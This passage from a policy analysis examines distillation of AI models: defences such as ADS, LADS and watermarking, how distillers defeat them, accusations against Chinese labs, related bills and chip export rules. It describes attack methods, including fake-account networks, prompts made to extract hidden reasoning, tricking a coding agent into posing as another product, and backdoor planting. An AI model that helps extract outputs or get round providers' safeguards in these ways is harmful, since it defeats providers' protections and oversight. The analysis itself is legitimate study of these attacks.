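Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher's probability for the next word $y$ after the text $x$, $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the stand-in's, and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the one the provider uses. The strength $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1. If there are only two possible words, and the teacher chooses the first 80% of the time and the stand-in 20%, then at $\gamma = 0.65$ the provider's model chooses it about 40% of the time. The responses therefore contain fewer of the choices that only the teacher would make, which are the most useful ones for training a student.

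Ma and colleagues instead had another model rewrite the teacher model's reasoning after the teacher had finished. They refined the rewriter's instructions by testing which versions most reduced the performance of small student models.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LADS, that aims to hinder distillation without making any single response worse. A model uses random numbers to choose its words. Under LADS, the provider groups questions by meaning and sets the random numbers by the group and by how many questions in that group the account has already asked. A user with one account gets fresh random numbers every time, but a distiller who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets the same numbers 50 times, and so receives many near-duplicates.

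When $T$ questions are sent from each of $K$ accounts, the bound on the student's error from having limited data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under the simplest version of LADS, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so extra accounts don't reduce it. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be without LADS.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The student is Llama-3.2-3B, except for LADS, which uses the larger Llama-3.1-8B. An adaptive student gives more weight to the most useful parts of its training data.

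| Defence | Student without the defence | Student with it | Adaptive student | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 57% | 34% | 52% | Accuracy falls from 87% to 82%; responses take 2.9 times as long |
| PoE | 57% | 39% | 49% | Accuracy falls from 87% to 82%; responses take 1.6 times as long |
| Trace rewriting | 58% | 9% | No better | Accuracy rises from 89% to 92%; most of the reasoning disappears |
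| LADS | 73% | 63% | Not tested | None for a user with one account |

ADS and PoE look much weaker once the student adapts. Allouah and colleagues' adaptive student sent the teacher no new queries, so a real distiller could probably do even better. ADS is also hard to tune. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller stand-in model without changing the strength setting, the teacher's own accuracy fell to 21%.

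Trace rewriting has by far the largest effect, but mostly because it deletes the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that the median trace in the GSM8K data published by Ma and colleagues had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The student's 9% is not far above the 3% that the same model reached when it trained on answers alone. Ma and colleagues also tested a student that paraphrased the traces. It did even worse, but the traces contained hardly any reasoning to recover. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected some of its mistakes. A frontier lab doesn't have a much better model that could do this.

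The same technique can make a student model identifiable. Ma and colleagues hid an association in 10% of the traces, and could then usually tell from 20 questions whether a model had trained on them, with almost no false alarms. This could help a lab prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it.

LADS affects honest users the least, but students still kept between 56% and 81% of what they would otherwise have gained from distillation, across five combinations of student and test. The experiment also favored LADS, because the distiller asked every question in ten different wordings. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS may protect less against a distiller who asks about many subjects or works out how the provider groups questions. LADS would also give less varied answers to researchers who run large evaluations from many accounts.

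### Results depend on the assumed distiller

Libon and colleagues argue that a student's score under a defence means little without knowing what the distiller could do. They want every test to state a query budget (how many times the distiller can call the model), a data budget (how many different questions it has), and the features the API offers. Good questions take a lot of work to write, but repeating one takes only another call, so the query budget can be much larger than the data budget. Most published tests assume that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the answer.

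A repeat of the ADS experiment used the same 5,231 questions and changed only these assumptions. Cleaning up the responses before training, which needs no extra queries, recovered much of the lost accuracy. When the distiller could make twice as many queries as it had questions, ADS made almost no difference at its three mildest settings. Letting the distiller write the start of each reply added about five more points, which supports Anthropic's decision to remove that feature.

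A provider can't easily set a low limit on queries, because a defence that makes answers worse also makes honest users ask again. If ADS lowers the teacher's accuracy to 70% and each attempt succeeds independently, a user needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per question on average, or about 7,500 queries for 5,231 questions. A distiller who makes no more queries than that doesn't stand out by volume. Libon and colleagues found that a query budget set in roughly this way was enough to undo nearly all of the protection at the stronger settings.

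This is a case study of one defence with small models. Repeating a query helps when the provider returns a damaged version of something useful, but much less when the provider withholds the same thing every time, as with hidden reasoning.

### When other labs still sell access

A follower can train on the outputs of any one strong model, so one lab's restrictions achieve little while a comparable lab still sells it access. Suppose three labs each have an independent 80% chance of detecting the follower's network of accounts. If they work separately, the chance that all three block it is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. If they share what they find, a single detection lets all three block it, and the chance rises to $1-0.2^3$, or about 99%.

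The real benefit of sharing would be smaller, because a network disguised well enough to fool one lab will often fool the others, and a distiller can start again with new accounts. Still, sharing seems worthwhile. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic asks for coordinated action by companies and governments. A bipartisan bill would make it easier for AI developers to exchange information about such attacks, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Another would have the standards agency NIST advise companies on defending themselves, as Johnson (2026) described in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

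Sharing can't help with labs that don't want to restrict access. Meta's chief executive has publicly defended distillation, and anyone who downloads an open model can use it as a teacher without an account. Existing measures haven't stopped distillation. In November 2026, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported that it was still spreading in China.

### Late or limited release

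A lab that sells its best model only to approved customers can check each one, so a distiller can no longer hide among millions of ordinary accounts. If every leading lab did this for six months after finishing a model, followers would have to learn from models at least six months old. But the labs would give up six months of sales to other customers, and any one of them could profit by ending its restrictions early.

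Limited release has so far been partial. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, but it sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards in those two fields. A distiller who gets past the other barriers can still train on Fable 5.2's outputs in most subjects.

Lambert gives a reason to doubt that even a complete delay would set followers back much. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Fable 5 to have learned much from it, so their developers evidently got that far without much help from it. The experiments with agents also showed that the newest model isn't always the best teacher. A delay would probably matter most in new fields, where Lambert thinks distillation helps most.

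Kevin Xu predicts that a cut-off would hurt independent labs most, and the accusations so far fit his prediction. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, notes in Interconnected that all three are independent companies short of good data. Large companies have other sources, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. Xu concedes that the large companies may also be distilling and that Anthropic may not have caught them.

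China also has no equivalent of the data suppliers Scale and Surge. One Chinese team told Xu's group that it had tried local suppliers and found their data poor. Xu still expects only a temporary setback, because a data industry is far easier to build than chipmaking equipment and would appear if labs needed it. This argument is plausible for the independent labs, though Xu doesn't estimate how long they would need. It is weaker for the large companies, because videos and records of phone use are a poor substitute for expert reasoning about mathematics or software.

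### Laws and sanctions

American law doesn't clearly forbid distillation. Just Security notes that a prosecutor could charge distillers with stealing trade secrets or accessing computers without authorisation, but it is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, and distillers in China are out of American prosecutors' reach.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), it would require the government to assess foreign attempts to extract closed American models and publicly list those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0. In mid-November, Hansen's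 *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse with the current Congress if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

The White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign distillation, on 23 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. But Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation and issued no comprehensive new policy on it. In November, the House's homeland security and China committees recommended that the government share information about threats and penalise illicit extraction.

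Just Security's first article proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then barring American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and finally blocking their dealings with American companies if they don't stop. Listing alone may not do much. Zhipu has kept releasing strong models, including GLM-5.2, since it was listed in January 2025, and other listed Chinese companies set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Harsher sanctions would risk retaliation, most seriously through China's controls on critical minerals.

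Lambert worries more about the effect on Americans. In Interconnects, he says Chinese companies would probably keep distilling despite a ban, while researchers and small companies in the West would avoid anything legally doubtful. Distillation is an ordinary research method, and even Nvidia's Nemotron models were distilled largely from Chinese open models. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he thinks legal risk or paperwork could drive people away from the Chinese ones. He thinks replacements would take at least six months to build and win users.

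The House bill is narrower than the policies Lambert fears, since it concerns foreign adversaries and closed American models. But the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so they could widen what the law covers by changing them. Sanctions could also affect Americans indirectly. If the government blocked all dealings with Moonshot, a company that had built a product on Moonshot's free models might not know whether it was allowed to download the next version.

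## The distillation accusations against Chinese labs and the evidence for them

Congress took up these bills after a long series of accusations. When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and since February 2026 American companies and agencies have made similar claims about most of China's leading labs. There is strong evidence that these labs took outputs in large quantities, but much less evidence about how much their models improved as a result, and nearly all of that is indirect.

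### What Anthropic found in its logs

A company that serves a model through an API can see where each request came from, which account sent it and how the customer paid. In February 2026, Anthropic used such records to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's response) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers and covers seven Chinese labs. The table takes the September counts for labs other than Alibaba from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. All the counts are minimums.

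| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day in the September period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July | 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| Alibaba | No figure | 151 million from May to July | 1.6 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No figure | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
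| Xiaomi | No figure | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |

These counts depend on what Anthropic managed to detect. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to American lawmakers in which the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September total covers an overlapping period, so the two figures can't be added together. But even if the September total includes all 28.8 million exchanges, another 122 million must have come in the eight weeks after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

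Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and compared the timing with MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers might also switch that quickly, but they don't usually use a large network of fake accounts.

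The prompts also look like attempts to produce training data. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Each Alibaba request included a fixed instruction that made Claude put its reasoning between text tags, where a program could easily collect it. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

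OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. In a memo to the House China committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around access restrictions. Google described a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic is unlikely to have misread its own data, since two competitors reported similar activity, but all three companies have the same commercial interest in making these accusations.

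### What the logs leave out

Anthropic can see which responses left its servers, but it can't directly see what a lab did with them. A lab may discard most of the responses it collects, or it may have wanted Claude for something other than text to imitate. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, which produces scores and little text worth imitating. Alibaba's staff used it to help build the company's own training systems. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly using Claude instead of its own Kimi model to answer some customers' requests, and of keeping the exchanges for training.

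The numbers are less certain still because Chinese users mostly reach Claude and other American models through "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests along and hide where they came from. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among their customers, who can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator could therefore attribute some traffic to the wrong lab, or count an engineer's everyday programming as distillation.

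Some of the resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data, which lets labs obtain outputs without sending any requests themselves. Anthropic would record those conversations as traffic from thousands of unrelated people, so its counts could be too low as well as too high.

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says its own research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in areas such as programming and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. This research is the most relevant evidence from any of the accusers, because Anthropic can train a student model on Claude's real outputs at a scale no university could afford. But the gain depends on the student model, and Anthropic doesn't have Alibaba's unreleased models or its other training data, so it can't make the most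 important comparison, between Qwen as it is and Qwen trained without Claude's outputs.

Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it sells a competing product and has long supported export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls don't work, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Counts of exchanges can't establish how much it depends on them. Anthropic added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Training on the outputs does, but sending prompts to an API takes hardly any computing power. Lambert draws nearly the opposite lesson in Interconnects, treating API access as a way for a lab that can't buy enough chips to get more computing power.

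### The government's case

The White House adopted the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. That may well be the motive, but it doesn't settle whether the campaigns took place.

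In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and the skills it wanted. For example, they say that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to make its Step 4 model better at programming, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into acting as a MiniMax product. Such details suggest that the agencies had access to logs or other intelligence. Some of the other details, including MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, so the advisory is only partly independent of the American companies' claims.

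The list for DeepSeek has serious problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out after that period, in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller GPT-4 model on the list existed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. In that case, we can learn little from the list about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The list also omits o1, whose reasoning OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying.

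Moonshot's list also has oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights and a licence that lets companies build on it freely. Training on that model's outputs is not the kind of extraction the agencies are complaining about. The list also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI had withdrawn by early 2024, well before the campaign began. It counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. Someone may have compiled the list from models that Moonshot staff had used or mentioned, without checking which ones had contributed to training. These oddities are a reason not to rely on any single entry, but they don't mean that the main accusation is false.

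The agencies also object to DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek says in its paper that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Including payments for American models' outputs is unlikely to change the figure much. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 37 billion tokens to raise the total by a tenth. A distiller saves much more on the leader's research, which an API customer doesn't pay for in full.

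The agencies infer their central claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they write "indicate" that distillation is the critical core of the companies' work. A large, well-organised operation shows that a company finds distillation useful, but a company can also put that much effort into saving a few weeks. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the statement that Beijing "likely" knew is also an inference. It is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed the campaigns.

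### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most prominent accusation about a single model concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company released in July 2026 and presented as comparable to Claude Fable 5. About a week later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers responded that he had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September advisory also accuses Moonshot of extracting "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

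Moonshot denied the accusation. One of its employees, Randy Xia, said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Wallstreetcn reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June, suspended it within days, and put it back on sale on 1 July, so Moonshot could have begun collecting its outputs a little earlier than Xia implied.

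With the joke, Xia also answers a stronger claim than the agencies made. Nobody could pre-train and refine a model of K3's size in two or three weeks, but a lab that had nearly finished one could add a last round of fine-tuning on new examples in that time. Moonshot could easily have collected those examples. At its average rate for May to July, it would have exchanged about 3.75 million prompts and responses with Claude models in 15 days. If only a tenth of them were usable answers from Fable 5, that would be 375,000 examples, nearly half as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

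Anthropic's records give the accusation some support. Its September report says that one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that nobody had tried to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. So at least one lab collected outputs from Fable.

Still, data added late could explain only a small part of K3's ability, and Lambert concluded the same from the dates. Moonshot's older data probably matters more. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million exchanges by February, and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025. If Claude contributed much to K3, it was probably through a year of outputs from models weaker than Fable 5.

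### Papers, patents and recruitment notices

Chinese researchers have themselves described many cases of distillation. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model. They published the paper in November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

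The most telling example comes from Alibaba, a leading lab. In April 2025, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then used it to train smaller Qwen models. So Alibaba has openly reported training on the outputs of American models, at least for small models and one kind of skill.

Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. Much of what Beijing promotes is the ordinary practice of shrinking a large model, which can be Chinese, to run on modest hardware.

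Chinese military researchers also distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for a July story carried by MyJoyOnline. A unit of the People's Liberation Army used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could process code inside military networks. Researchers at a university with ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media. These are serious security concerns, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap models well behind the frontier, and the systems trained on them do narrow jobs. These cases are weak evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot builds a flagship model.

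The July review got most of its papers from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, so Jamestown's own study, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, isn't separate evidence. In it, Cheung argues from these papers that Chinese institutions are deliberately copying the reasoning of Western models. He notes that Chinese journals can take one or two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and probably understate what researchers can do now.

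Some of Cheung's examples don't fit his argument. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an effort to avoid detection in distillation attacks. Its title shows that it is about planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together, using distillation to make the flaw harder to notice. It isn't about copying an American model. Three of his footnotes also seem to be mixed up. He calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in his summary, but writes in the conclusion that its role "is not decisive", which fits his evidence better.

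Cheung also relies on how Chinese models identify themselves. In a study by Lee and colleagues, questions designed to get past a model's usual description of itself led Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. Distillation could explain these answers, but the web has also contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT since 2023, and a model trained on enough of it may pick up the name without anyone at the lab querying a rival's model.

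A hidden watermark would be more convincing evidence, since Ma and colleagues showed that a provider can plant one in its model's outputs and later detect it in a model trained on them. Cheung reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. If the government published its test and the results for each model, outsiders could at least check whether a given lab had trained on watermarked outputs, though not how much its model had gained from them.

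### How China and its labs reply

Chinese officials have mostly answered in general terms. The commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China's AI comes from technological self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry didn't address any of the allegations about particular companies. None of the six companies named in the US advisory replied to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

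The accused companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company that had broken OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms would have legal reasons to keep quiet, but one that had done nothing wrong might also not want to discuss its training data. Still, nobody has publicly disputed the number of accounts, the dates or the methods.

DeepSeek gave a fuller answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's R1 paper after peer review. DeepSeek said V3's base model had been trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it hadn't added such material on purpose. It also said the base model's data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and that R1 hadn't been trained on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models.

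This account is plausible because OpenAI hid nearly all of o1's reasoning, and other labs have since shown that DeepSeek's published method works. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that the replications made him think it hadn't needed to. But the reviewers had to take the description of the training data largely on trust. The account also covers only V3 and R1, so it doesn't address Anthropic's claim about 12 million exchanges in July 2026, which would have gone into later models.

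American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. Three people told Reuters that the American side warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no specific commitments. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

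Both descriptions could be accurate, because outputs and engineering make each other more valuable. In a made-up example, a lab would gain 2 points on a test from its engineering alone, 1 from American models' outputs alone, and 10 from the two together. It would lose 8 of those 10 points without the outputs and 9 without the engineering, so each side could truthfully say that its favoured factor accounts for most of the improvement. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts this kind of dependence, since a lab needs its own skill to use what it takes.

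Test scores alone also can't show whether Chinese labs distilled American models. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, charts how Chinese models closed in on American ones. But its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges genuine Chinese advances in engineering.

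### Is 16 million exchanges a lot?

Anthropic's February total can look tiny or enormous depending on the comparison. Anthropic gave no figure for the length of an exchange, so assume 2,000 tokens. Then the three labs together obtained

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

This is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. By that comparison, distillation seems negligible.

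But labs mostly use a stronger model's answers in fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February equal nearly a fifth of that number, although their tokens equal only about 0.002% of the number used to pre-train V3. This compares only sizes and doesn't mean that Claude wrote a fifth of R1's examples, most of which DeepSeek generated with its own models. The next table makes both comparisons for several of Anthropic's counts.

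| Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of V3's pre-training tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February: 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 0.19 times |
| DeepSeek, two weeks of July: 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.16% | 15 times |
| Three labs, reported in February: 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2% | 20 times |
| Alibaba, May to July: 151 million | 302 billion | 2% | 189 times |

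The amount of data collected depends heavily on the length of each exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is reasonable for long programming tasks, and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That would be 1% to 2.7% of V3's pre-training data. Lambert compared it with the fine-tuning set for his team's Olmo 3, which had about 20 billion tokens. He thought his team could sensibly have made that set ten times larger. By that standard, the two labs had as much data as a serious developer could use, or more.

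He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, probably the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. That was a fair reading in February, but the July figure weakens it. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek's daily exchanges with Claude outnumbered the examples in R1's entire fine-tuning set.

The comparison with pre-training makes the dependence look small because it treats all tokens as equally useful. Most of the trillions of pre-training tokens are ordinary web text, and removing 0.2% of them at random would make almost no difference. Worked solutions to difficult problems are much rarer. The 1,000 examples that were enough to improve the model in the *s1* experiment contained far less text than even DeepSeek's February total.

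Counting each exchange as a fine-tuning example overstates the gain, because it assumes that a lab keeps everything and that every exchange teaches something new. *s1* also showed that extra examples can quickly stop helping. And in agent work, one example is usually a whole session with many exchanges. MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's programming and tool use. If an average session took 50 exchanges, its 13 million exchanges would make up 260,000 sessions, which is still more than the 100,000 that Raoof and colleagues used to train a capable agent.

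A better measure of dependence is the cost of replacing the outputs. Suppose a lab wants 150,000 worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, a leading American model would write them for about $4,500. Human experts paid $100 per solution would cost $15 million, and it would take months to recruit them and check their work. Compared with hiring experts, access to the American model is extremely valuable. But an open Chinese model could write the same number of solutions for a few thousand dollars or less. If they were nearly as good, losing access to the American model would cost the lab very little.

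Whether an open model can replace a commercial one as a teacher therefore depends on the skill. For school mathematics, an open teacher was as good as a commercial one in the experiments with small student models. For long programming tasks or research-level science, the best American models may have had no open substitute in mid-2026, and the labs mostly targeted those areas. The trouble they took to get past Anthropic's defences suggests that they didn't consider the open alternatives good enough, though the access may simply have been cheap.

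Better evidence may come from Anthropic's latest defences against distillation. In October, the company said early results showed that these defences had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese labs depended heavily on Claude, their next models should improve more slowly in programming and agent work than in fields where they have good data of their own. The effect would be hard to see at first, because the labs still have the hundreds of millions of exchanges they collected earlier and can query other companies' models.

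## How many advanced chips reach Chinese labs under export controls

Anthropic can close a distiller's account within minutes, but cutting off chips takes much longer. After more than three years of American export controls, China probably still had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips its companies rent abroad. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's.

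### What the rules measure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export rules. Its main measures are total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

$$\text{TPP} = T \times b, \qquad \text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

Here $T$ is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, and $b$ is the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is meant to stop a manufacturer from selling several small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to connect.

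Later rules also limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Bandwidth matters most for serving users, because the chip has to read the model's active weights again for every token it generates. If those weights take 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes per second can generate at most 100 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100-equivalents |
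|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 0.3 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19 | 3,350 | 1 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 4,800 | 1 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 2.3 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has only 15% of the H100's processing performance but reads its memory faster. A Chinese company could therefore run models for users quite well on H20s but would need a great many of them to train a large model.

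### How the rules changed

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips | Nvidia replaced the A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| November 2023 | Link speed no longer counts; performance density does | A800 and H800 sales ended; Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | China found it harder to make its own AI chips |
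| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | Washington agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales could resume |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Chinese buyers could get much better chips than the H20 |
| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries | BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's offices abroad need a licence too |
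| November 2026 | Controls on overseas data centres | Renting large amounts of computing power abroad now requires a licence |

The second of these rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800 to China. Its main limit, which is still in force, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density is also at least 5.92 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Weaker limits began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 was just below both of these weaker limits.

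BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence for a chip as good as the H200. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the H200 qualifies but the B200 doesn't. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has sold to customers in the United States.

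This easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. This is odd if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can do, since the US government can monitor a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Inner Mongolia.

Some exporters doubted that they needed a licence for such overseas offices. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Biden administration had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had, though Holland & Knight (2026), a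 law firm, pointed out that the guidance didn't define the term.

### The November 2026 rule

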